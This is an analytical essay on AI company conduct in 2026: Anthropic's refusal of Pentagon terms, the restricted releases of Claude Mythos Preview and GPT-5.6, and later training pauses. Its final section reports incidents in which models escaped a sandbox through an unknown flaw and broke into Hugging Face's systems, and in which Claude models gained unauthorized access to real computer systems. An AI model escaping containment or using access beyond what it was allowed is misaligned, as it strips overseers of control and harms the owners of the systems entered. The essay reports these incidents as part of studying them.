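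Anthropic's case mixes two categories. It is signaling when it keeps its old standards as recommendations and calls them the "north star" of its planning. It also reinterpreted what a responsible developer owes the public by arguing that the risk that matters is the whole industry's, not just that of its own models.

An explanation that fits one of these categories may still be true. For example, a coding model might really need different limits. But none of the companies argued that releasing dangerous models without safeguards is acceptable, just as Iraq did not defend gas as humane in the 1980s. The companies seem to have expected criticism and wanted to reduce it, so N was probably above zero. But N was smaller than the temptation, since they released all three models.

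### Laws that require the same conduct

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large AI developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. Companies that sign the Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act must define risk levels, including at least one that their models have not reached. A company that follows its framework today may therefore be obeying the law rather than a norm.

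European law is a much stronger deterrent than SB 53. SB 53 allows a penalty of at most $1 million per violation, or 0.02 percent of the $5 billion that a year's pause might have cost Anthropic. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that European regulators can now fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, which is $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion. Neither fine would by itself make a year's pause worthwhile, so neither law explains very costly restraint well. At $5 billion a year, a pause would cost nearly $14 million a day, so avoiding a $600 million fine could justify a delay of about six weeks, while avoiding a single SB 53 penalty would not justify even one day. European law is therefore a strong rival explanation for extra tests and short delays, while SB 53 is one only for cheaper steps such as publishing a report.

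The law also gives companies a reason to promise less, since a detailed promise can become a legal duty. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes this framework as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy. The separation unintentionally helps researchers, because if Anthropic does something that only its voluntary policy requires, SB 53 is a less likely explanation.

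Anthropic's new risk reports don't do well on that test because, as Williams and Freund note, they contain much the same information that companies are expected to provide under SB 53 and the European code. The May 2025 safeguards do better because Anthropic adopted them before either applied.

Companies' excuses have also become harder to interpret. When xAI argued in August 2025 that its limit did not cover a coding model, it mainly risked criticism. By February 2026, when OpenAI called the wording of its commitment ambiguous, admitting a breach could have meant admitting to breaking California law. Lawyers would have recommended much the same answer even if nobody had thought the release was wrong.

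Other laws can also have this effect. Anthropic disclosed in a document for its share offering that it had met its research threshold, and Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. Companies that mislead investors in such documents can face lawsuits, so the disclosure is hardly evidence that Anthropic disclosed this because it felt bound by its safety policy.

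## Limits on military use of AI models

In February 2026, the same week Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, the Pentagon gave the company a deadline to choose between its limits on military use and its government business. The Pentagon made the same demand of Anthropic's main American competitors, so their answers help show how widely AI companies shared Anthropic's objections.

### Bans that came before the big contracts

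In 2018 Google was working for the Pentagon on Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage to help choose targets. Employees protested, several resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract, which Fortune (2026) describes as lucrative. Google also pledged not to build AI for weapons or surveillance, according to Memorandum's *Google's Pentagon Pact & The End Of Big Tech Neutrality* (2026). A norm probably did constrain Google here, since it gave up the contract after its own staff objected, and the pledge mostly formalized that decision.

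In January 2024, OpenAI removed the general ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policies but still forbade customers to use its models to develop weapons or harm people. It said it wanted clearer rules and that some national security work fit its mission, such as cybersecurity tools it was developing with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Google removed its pledge in February 2025. Google executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika justified the change by saying that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead.

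Much larger contracts followed within months. In June 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million, and in July it offered the same amount each to Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, according to Breaking Defense (2025). OpenAI is not publicly known to have turned down a large military customer while its ban was in force, so the ban may have restrained very little. The DARPA project suggests that the ban was starting to constrain OpenAI by the time the company removed it.

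Both companies lifted their bans as military demand and competition between countries were growing. The timing therefore fits Google's stated reason, competition between countries, as well as it fits the explanation that the bans had survived only because the companies lost little by keeping them.

### What Anthropic refused

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. The company's policy for military users allowed them to analyze foreign intelligence, collect some kinds of it, and carry out offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The policy prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons pick and attack targets without a human decision. Anthropic could not see what the military did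 with Claude and had no technical means of stopping uses that broke these two limits.

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (the administration's name for the secretary of defense), extended the demand to all AI suppliers in January 2026. Officials had 180 days to add the clause to contracts, according to Carahsoft's *Guidance Department of War AI Strategy*.

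Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not those two. On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27. If it refused, Hegseth would label it a "supply chain risk" and stop it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with it, or any other federal agency, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without restrictions.

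Anthropic refused on February 26. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gave a different reason for each limit. He called mass surveillance incompatible with democratic values even where it is legal. Agencies can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He said current AI is too unreliable to control fully autonomous weapons. But he thought such weapons might prove critical to national defense, and offered to help make the technology reliable enough.

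The refusal was narrow. When the Pentagon complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, Amodei confirmed that the company had no objection to it. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, June 2026) cites a report that Anthropic engineers were working inside the National Security Agency on offensive cyber operations. Even the two limits may have been flexible. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, testified that Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions to one of them if the military called for permission.

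### What the refusal put at risk

On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws.

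The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* (2026) summarizes court filings in which Anthropic's executives estimated the losses. The last column compares these estimates with the company's annual revenue at the time, about $20 billion.

| Revenue at risk | Amount per year | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| The 2025 Pentagon contract | up to $100 million | 0.5% |
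| All existing and expected Pentagon contracts | more than $150 million | 0.75% |
| All expected public-sector business | more than $500 million | 2.5% |
| The whole business, if customers took the sanctions at their broadest | "multiple billions" | 10% or more |

Anthropic had reason to make the losses look large, since it was asking judges to stop the sanctions. On March 5, four days before it sued, Amodei (2026) reassured customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the vast majority of them were unaffected. This is compatible with the filings, because Amodei was describing the formal designation, while the filings also covered customers who feared something broader. Some customers did fear that, and one financial technology company halved a $10 million contract, while a partner moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a competing model.

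The company's expectations on February 26 matter more than its later losses. It knew it would probably lose its Pentagon business, and Hegseth had described the wider sanctions to Amodei's face. But it didn't know whether he would carry out the threat or whether judges would block him. Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic saw a 25 percent chance of losing $2 billion and otherwise expected to lose $150 million. The expected loss was then

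0.25 × $2 billion + 0.75 × $150 million ≈ $610 million,

or about 3 percent of revenue. The temptation was smaller than that, because serving these customers also costs money. It was still far larger than anything Amazon gave up by refusing to sell face recognition to the police.

Government lawyers later argued that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude regardless of what its contract allowed. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California took this as a concession that accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have spared the company. If so, refusing hurt Anthropic less than it seemed to. But Hegseth had told Anthropic that the outcome depended on its answer, and the company had no reason to assume otherwise.

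### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. The federal district court in California suspended the sanctions on March 26 and ruled on August 27 that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public. The judge pointed out that the Pentagon had given Anthropic high security clearances while the same limits were in force. Michael had also emailed Amodei on March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, saying they were "very close" to a deal.

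The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., handled the designation under the other law and declined in April to suspend it. On September 25 the judges upheld it by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulation. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, argued on November 20 that the court would probably grant the request. For now, Anthropic remains shut out of the Pentagon's supply chain, but the ban on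 its business with other agencies and with contractors' civilian work has no legal force.

The courts' disagreement also affects how to interpret the refusal. If the appeals court is right, refusing was enough to cause Anthropic heavy losses. If the California court is right, Anthropic might have lost much less by refusing quietly, and part of its loss came from arguing its case in public. A company that wanted publicity would also have argued in public, which makes that motive a little more plausible. However, newspapers had been covering the dispute since January, quoting Hegseth, so Anthropic could not have kept it private by staying silent.

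### Other reasons Anthropic might have refused

Lack of profit is a very poor explanation for the refusal. Anthropic had a real buyer and a contract with a price, and its annualized public-sector revenue had grown fourfold between December and January. The case resembles the earlier example of the refused customer, where the evidence favored a norm over lack of profit by 12 to 1. The threats made the refusal even harder to explain by profit alone.

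Fear of the law doesn't explain Anthropic's refusal either, because the Pentagon was asking only for lawful uses and the government was pressing the company to agree. Amodei says that Anthropic also gave up several hundred million dollars by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That may be more than the Pentagon contract was worth, but the decision is weaker evidence of a norm because the American government also wanted those companies cut off.

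Anthropic may have hoped to win customers by standing up to the government, but in February it would have had to weigh uncertain goodwill against a specific threat. Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, told Fortune (2026) in early March that the dispute was "a nightmare situation for Anthropic" and that businesses would put projects on hold. By June, Goldstein described the company's growth as explosive, but Anthropic had also released much better models by then, and growth in June can't show what it expected in February. As a rough judgment, a company with real objections was about three times as likely to refuse as one looking for good publicity.

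Recruitment is harder to separate from a norm. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, so the refusal earned it respect among people it would like to hire. Anthropic could have foreseen this from the protests over Project Maven. But if researchers prefer a company because they think these uses of AI are wrong, their preference is part of N, the cost the norm adds. The same is true of pressure from Anthropic's own staff, though it isn't publicly known how many would have left if the company had given in.

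Doubts about reliability explain part of the refusal. Amodei's stated objection to autonomous weapons would disappear if the models became reliable enough. Anthropic also had an ordinary business reason to refuse, because an accident with an unreliable weapon could have damaged its business.

Surveillance is a better test of whether safety norms constrain behavior, because Anthropic's main objection to it would get stronger as models improve. Anthropic did warn in emails to the Pentagon that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended, but it argued mainly that AI makes lawful surveillance far more powerful than lawmakers had foreseen.

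Anthropic may also have been bargaining. Hegseth had praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and his threat to compel Anthropic to supply it suggested that the Pentagon badly wanted to keep Claude. A company that expected a compromise would have refused on February 26 almost as readily as one acting on principle. It would also have written much the same emails, since they were addressed to the Pentagon's negotiator.

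Anthropic's conduct after the sanctions is more informative. It kept trading drafts until March 4 but did not give up the two limits. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that at the end of April it was still the only major AI developer without a deal. A company that was only bargaining would have been more likely to settle once the losses began. This evidence favors principle over bargaining by perhaps two to one. It would be stronger if the court's order in March had not relieved much of the pressure, or if it were clear that the government would still have accepted a settlement.

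### How competitors answered

These comparisons suggest that Anthropic gave up money because people there thought the two uses were wrong or too dangerous. They can't show whether this was a norm or one company's conviction.

The other companies' answers help distinguish between the possible explanations. All should have accepted the Pentagon's terms if AI companies avoid these uses only when they are unprofitable, and all should have refused if the industry shared a strong norm against such uses. If only one company held that conviction, the answers should have differed. The best comparison is among the four companies that received contracts of the same size in 2025.

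| Company | Answer | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Accepted by February 23 | Any lawful purpose |
| OpenAI | Accepted on February 27 | All lawful purposes, with some written limits and its own safety systems |
| Google | Accepted in late April | Reportedly any lawful government purpose, with safety settings it will adjust on request |
| Anthropic | Refused on February 26 | None agreed |

On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for "lawful operational use" on its classified networks. The companies were these three competitors, Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA, Oracle and the startup Reflection. In a letter to Hegseth, US Senator Warren (2026) complained that he had not disclosed the contracts. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* attributes the wording of Google's terms to a single anonymous source.

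Conviction best explains the split among the companies. A difference in profit would not explain it, because Anthropic was already well established in classified work and had at least as much to lose as the others. The split rules out an industry norm strong enough to outweigh the Pentagon's money and threats, though a weaker norm could still exist.

There are signs of such a norm. OpenAI and Google both say they share Anthropic's two limits, and a Google spokesperson told Axios that there was a "private and public sector consensus" behind them. People also treated the deals as breaches. Nearly 600 Google employees signed a letter against their company's deal, Fortune reports. OpenAI's agreement drew so much criticism that the company negotiated stricter terms within days, according to The Intercept (2026). By Jurkovich's standard, these reactions are evidence that some people hold AI companies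 to a shared expectation. Hegseth, however, told Amodei that no other supplier had ever raised these concerns. He had a reason to exaggerate, but if he was even roughly right, the other companies had not pressed their customer on the limits.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) publishes a clause against using the company's models to direct autonomous weapons, but the clause applies only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already requires human control. Warren notes that no law forbids the military to use lethal autonomous weapons. OpenAI relies more on providing its models only over the cloud, arguing that a fully autonomous weapon would have to run a model on board.

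The surveillance terms changed more. The original contract ruled out only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. The wording OpenAI added on March 2 prohibits deliberate tracking of Americans, including with data the government has bought, the practice Amodei had singled out. The new wording still covers only intentional surveillance, so other searches could collect Americans' data.

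If that wording is effective, criticism led OpenAI to adopt most of one of Anthropic's limits while keeping the contract. It would also mean that the Pentagon gave OpenAI something it had refused Anthropic, so the companies did not face quite the same offer. Warren asked Hegseth whether the Pentagon had done this. OpenAI says it asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company.

Google seems to set a different limit. Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* reports that in February, after an internal ethics review, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. Two months later it agreed to supply a general model that the military could use for almost anything. Google may object to building a weapon itself but not to selling a tool that others could put in one. Withdrawing was also a smaller sacrifice than the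 $100 million suggests, because Google might not have won.

Google's staff got the company to drop Project Maven in 2018 but could not stop its classified deal in 2026. Either the employees' disapproval had become less damaging to the company, or the gain from military work had grown. The sanctions on Anthropic had increased that gain, because by April a company that accepted the Pentagon's terms also avoided similar sanctions. Of the three competitors, only xAI is known to have agreed before Hegseth delivered his ultimatum to Anthropic, so its acceptance is the clearest sign that a company had little objection to the terms.

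Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented from the appeals court's ruling, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same designation. A company that accepts while the ruling stands may have no objection to these uses, or may object strongly but be afraid to say so. Another company's refusal would be much better evidence of a shared norm than Anthropic's was, because that company would know from the start that the threat was real.

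## Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6, two models released to selected customers

In February 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to loosen its limits. In June the White House instead asked OpenAI to hold back a new model, GPT-5.6. Anthropic had already held back one of its own models, Claude Mythos Preview, in April. Each company gave its new model to a few selected customers, then released it or a comparable one to the public within about two months. The two releases probably had different causes, though they look alike from outside.

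### Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in video software, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw.

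Anthropic gave access to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. They were to use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers could exploit them. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage. After that, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

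Anthropic wanted to offer models this capable to everyone eventually, but said it first needed safeguards that could block their most dangerous output. On June 9, 63 days after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Its classifiers pass requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. The existing partners received Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the cybersecurity safeguards.

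Three days later, the government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic took the models offline for everyone to comply. It objected in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had shown it only a minor way around the safeguards. Fable 5 returned a few days before GPT-5.6 became public.

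### GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on June 26 in three versions: Sol, the most capable; Terra, a mid-range model; and Luna, the cheapest. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the government had asked it to start with a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI agreed because it thought this was the best way to reach a general release within weeks. But it argued that such a process should not become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses, foreign partners and people who defend computer systems.

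OpenAI sent officials the names of customers, and the officials gave feedback, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). WIRED reported in *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* that OpenAI's executives could not say how the government made its choices.

The request came 24 days after President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary process for models with advanced hacking skills. Under that process, a developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received the model, and could choose those partners together with officials. An abandoned draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive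 Order* (2026), while some in the industry wanted 14. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that some officials had publicly compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", but the order rules out mandatory licensing.

OpenAI agreed to the request before the voluntary process existed. The preview lasted 13 days. Enterprise DNA's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that there were roughly 20 partner organizations and that the administration cleared the public launch on July 9 after further federal testing.

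### What each explanation predicts

Five explanations could account for either release. They make different predictions about when the limit on access would begin, what the model would cost, who would get it and what would end the limit.

| Explanation | Start of the limit | Price | Who gets access | End of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety norm | When tests reveal a dangerous ability | Low or free for people who reduce the danger | Defenders | Working safeguards |
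| Government pressure | After a request or threat | The usual price | Customers whom officials accept | Official clearance |
| Scarce computing power | When demand exceeds capacity | High, to ration use | Few customers, or those who pay most | New capacity or a cheaper model |
| Sale to high-paying customers | When the model is well ahead of its rivals | High for as long as the lead lasts | Whoever pays most | A rival's equally good model |
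| Publicity | Near a product launch or fundraising round | Any | Famous companies and reviewers | A general release while attention is high |

The record of the two releases is as follows.

| | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | April 7, with no known government request | June 26, after a government request |
| Price | Free credits, then $25 and $125 | $5 and $30 for Sol |
| Access | About 50 organizations, later about 200 | About 20 partners, whose names OpenAI gave to officials |
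| End | A comparable model with new safeguards after 63 days | Government clearance after 13 days |

### Why Anthropic limited Mythos Preview

Government pressure does not explain well why Anthropic first limited access to the model. Officials may have privately asked for the limit, since Anthropic had discussed the model with them before announcing it, but the known pressure came later. Lowenkron and Anderson report in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House* that at the end of April the White House opposed a plan to give about 70 more organizations access. Officials worried about misuse, with some reason, because a group of unauthorized users had gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it.

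Officials also feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more customers without slowing the government's use. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that the National Security Agency was one of the users. On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organizations after working with the government. The government may therefore have been responsible for some of the restraint in May, even if Anthropic made the original decision.

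Anthropic was short of computing power. In a Bloomberg interview, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei said the company had planned for tenfold growth in a year, or about 1.8-fold per quarter. Revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. If demand for computing power grew in step with revenue, it was about 70 percent above plan by the end of March.

But Anthropic was still short of capacity when it released Fable 5. The company planned to remove the model from its subscription plans after two weeks and restore it when it had enough capacity. It could have rationed Mythos Preview the same way in April.

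Fable 5 and Mythos 5 allow a cleaner comparison because they are the same underlying model at the same price, $10 and $50 per million tokens, so a typical request should need about the same computing power. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 only to vetted partners. In September it released new versions of both and kept that division, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Neither scarce computing power nor a search for rich customers explains why the version with fewer safeguards is harder to get. This evidence favors concern about misuse over scarce computing power as the explanation for the arrangement since June, by perhaps ten to one. For the restrictions on Mythos Preview in April, the ratio is nearer two to one, because that model cost two and a half times as much per token and may have been much harder to serve.

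The high price of Mythos Preview fits a plan to sell to rich customers. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models, which makes Mythos Preview five times as expensive as Opus. But a company trying to profit from exclusivity would be unlikely to have started by giving each of the first 50 or so organizations free credits worth about $2 million. It would also have kept the price up for longer. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many rivals would have comparable models in 6 to 12 months, yet the company cut the price by 60 percent a week later.

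Publicity is harder to rule out. Anthropic was considering raising money at the time, reportedly at a valuation of $900 billion. *Anthropic’s Mythos and the PR battle over AI risk* quotes Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, as calling the announcement a "marketing post with purposely vague language". No outside body chose the eleven partners, which included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA. Amodei's interviewer listed those four among Anthropic's biggest backers.

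Anthropic's statements about its safeguards also deserve some skepticism. On June 2 it wrote that it had "yet to develop" safeguards strong enough for a general release. On June 9 it called its safeguards robust enough and released Fable 5. The first statement was at best out of date, because outside testers had already been attacking those safeguards for weeks.

The danger was real. By June the partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 serious flaws. Simon Willison, an independent developer with no product to promote, also judged the restriction necessary (Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). This doesn't settle the motive, because a company can still use a true warning to seek publicity. The continued limit on Mythos 5 is better evidence of motive, because a company that wanted only attention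 would have had little reason to keep vetting customers months later.

Amodei said that withholding Mythos hurt Anthropic commercially. The loss was probably smaller than the demand for the model would suggest. A company whose computers are already fully booked gives up only the extra money it could have made by running the new model on them instead of an older one. Suppose, for illustration, that this extra was 10 percent of revenue of $20 billion a year. Over 63 days, Anthropic would have lost

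0.10 × $20 billion × 63/365 ≈ $345 million.

That is more than Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth per year, but far less than a year's pause would cost. Anthropic was therefore probably tempted to release the model sooner, and concern about misuse is the best single explanation for why it waited.

It is less clear that this concern was a norm. Axios reported in June that OpenAI also reserves unrestricted access to its models with advanced hacking skills for vetted researchers, government bodies and corporate partners. Either a shared expectation or a shared fear of being sued after a cyberattack would produce this pattern.

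### Why OpenAI limited GPT-5.6

For GPT-5.6, government pressure fits all four predictions. OpenAI limited the release after a request, officials reviewed the customers, and the public launch followed their clearance. According to ndurner in *GPT 5.6 release*, Sol cost the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.5, so OpenAI was not using price to ration the model or charging extra for early access. OpenAI did say when it lacked capacity. It limited a faster version of Sol, which runs on special chips, to select customers while it added more capacity.

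The limit also covered all three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna. Terra performed about as well as GPT-5.5, which was already public, at half the price. OpenAI reported better hacking skills in Terra and Luna, but a company worried mainly about a new danger would have had more reason to hold back only Sol.

The choice of customers is some evidence that publicity was a motive for GPT-5.6's limited release. ndurner names Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes widely about AI, and Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist, among those with early access, and neither is known for defending critical infrastructure. By July 8 early reviewers were praising the model's speed and creativity, according to Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026). But OpenAI could have courted reviewers without sending their names to the government.

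OpenAI's own caution may have contributed. It wrote that Sol was below the Critical threshold in its safety framework. But it said it was phasing the release partly because tests could not capture every way people might use the model. On June 26 Roytburg and Nolan reported that people would spend two more weeks trying to break the safeguards before the launch. The preview lasted almost exactly two weeks, so OpenAI might have held a short preview anyway.

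The best evidence that OpenAI's own caution was not the main cause of the limit is that the company attributed it to the government and complained about it. A company that holds back out of conviction usually wants the credit. If the government was the main cause, the probability that OpenAI would make such a statement might be 0.5. If its own caution was the main cause, the probability might be 0.1, since it could still have blamed officials to placate impatient customers. On these estimates, the statement favors government pressure by a ratio of 5 to 1.

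OpenAI could see the risk of refusing even if nobody threatened it, because the government had forced Anthropic's best models offline two weeks earlier. That risk belongs in C, not in N, even though OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary. By complying, OpenAI lost 13 days of general sales, including some when Fable 5 was unavailable and customers would have had fewer alternatives. Even a modest chance of an open-ended ban would have outweighed that loss.

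### Whether Anthropic's choice shaped the government's request

State pressure was the more immediate cause of OpenAI's restraint, but Anthropic's restraint in April may have helped create that pressure. Roytburg and Nolan report that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told readers the United States had had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026), a newsletter commentary, traces the June order to Anthropic's decision not to release the model.

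Amodei told Bloomberg that when some companies behave responsibly, others "will look bad if they don't do the right thing" and often follow grudgingly. The penalty he describes is embarrassment, which is part of N, but with GPT-5.6 the penalty would have come from the state. If Anthropic's example did persuade officials to expect limited releases, the company's own scruple in April became part of C for its competitor in June, much as the early taboo on geoengineering research later became a practical obstacle.

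The order of events can't establish this, because Mythos Preview's abilities could have alarmed officials however Anthropic had released it. If Anthropic had put it on general sale, a wave of cyberattacks might have led to stricter controls on OpenAI. Officials were also more restrictive than Anthropic. They opposed its plan to add partners in April, and in June they forced it to withdraw a model that it considered safe.

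Like Project Glasswing, the order gives trusted partners early access so that they can protect critical infrastructure. This similarity is only weak evidence of imitation, because security researchers have long told software makers about flaws before telling the public, and officials could have borrowed the idea from them.

Several kinds of records would help to separate the influence of Anthropic's decision from that of the model's abilities:

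- Drafts of the government's plans from before it learned of Mythos Preview would show whether officials already wanted trusted partners to receive models first.
- OpenAI's launch plans from before and after April 7 would show whether it added a limited preview before the government asked for one. If it did, and its staff cited Anthropic, the influence was direct.
- Requests to other developers would show whether officials also sought limited releases for models with dangerous abilities in fields such as biology, where they had no equivalent of Project Glasswing to copy.
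- Messages between officials and OpenAI would show whether anyone held up Anthropic's release as the standard to meet.

A message from officials that mentioned how Anthropic had released Claude Mythos Preview would be the most persuasive, because officials who worried only about what GPT-5.6 could do would have had little reason to bring it up.

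## The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic between August and November 2026

OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 in June at the government's request. In August it slowed work on a more powerful model, Astra, apparently on its own initiative. A White House official said the company had informed the administration voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. By the end of November, OpenAI had halted some of its training twice and dropped a planned release, and Anthropic had postponed training its next model.

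Both companies had just had accidents while testing their models' hacking ability. In July OpenAI disclosed that several models had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched its records and found three tests in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported similar behavior by Claude Mythos 5.

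| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Late July | Has disclosed the Hugging Face break-in and stopped some research work | Discloses three incidents and pauses some tests and training |
| August 7 | Says Astra may have reached its Critical threshold | |
| August 14 | | Says its safeguards make a pause unnecessary |
| August 18 | Discloses a two-week training pause and a larger run on hold | |
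| August 28 | Restarts the larger run | |
| August 31 | | Discloses its own pause |
| September 1 | Rates Astra Critical and says it is safe enough to release | |
| September 20 to October 1 | Pauses training and testing of its most capable models | |
| Late September | Drops the release of another model | |
| November 30 | | Announces a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model, and a pause in general releases |

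A model is Critical under OpenAI's safety framework if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) states that the company could not rule out that its model Astra met this threshold. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

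The later announcement, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), covered more than Astra. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It had also expanded automated monitoring of its models' actions, which adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used by the monitored work.

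After these delays, OpenAI released Astra to the public as GPT-6 Astra. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that the British government said its institute had tested the model before the release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) describes how OpenAI limited the strongest hacking tools to a smaller group of users. Anthropic had done much the same with Mythos 5.

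### How differently the companies acted in August

In mid-August, the companies seemed to have made opposite choices. Anthropic published a 186-page risk report and argued that its most capable models did not require a pause as long as it followed the report's safeguards. OpenAI announced its pause four days later, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* described the two as publicly diverging. A researcher scoring them that week would have recorded a pause at OpenAI but not at Anthropic.

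OpenAI announced a broad pause, while Anthropic made a narrower one that it did not mention for weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed that after the July incidents the company had paused its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models "for several weeks". Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company had also paused tests of the models' hacking skills, and that it had earlier claimed no pause was needed. Some of the training was still on hold at the end of August.

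Anthropic's silence is evidence that the original pause wasn't for publicity. The probability that the company would keep quiet for that long might be 0.1 if it had paused to attract attention and 0.5 if it was trying to fix a problem, which gives a ratio of 5 to 1 against publicity. But a company can fix a problem because it thinks it should, because it fears a lawsuit, or because the problem makes its models worse, and the silence doesn't help distinguish these motives.

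Four differences between the companies might explain why OpenAI's pause was broader: their accidents, their rules, their preparation and their competitive position.

The accidents are the best explanation for why either company paused at all, because each began by stopping the kind of work that had gone wrong. OpenAI's models had used a previously unknown flaw to get out of a sealed environment, so the company stopped research runs that could execute code or reach the internet, then checked them one by one. In Anthropic's three cases, an outside tester's environment had internet access by mistake, so the models did not need to break out. Anthropic paused outside tests and briefly stopped its own. OpenAI had more to repair in its own infrastructure, which partly explains why the two pauses differed in scope.

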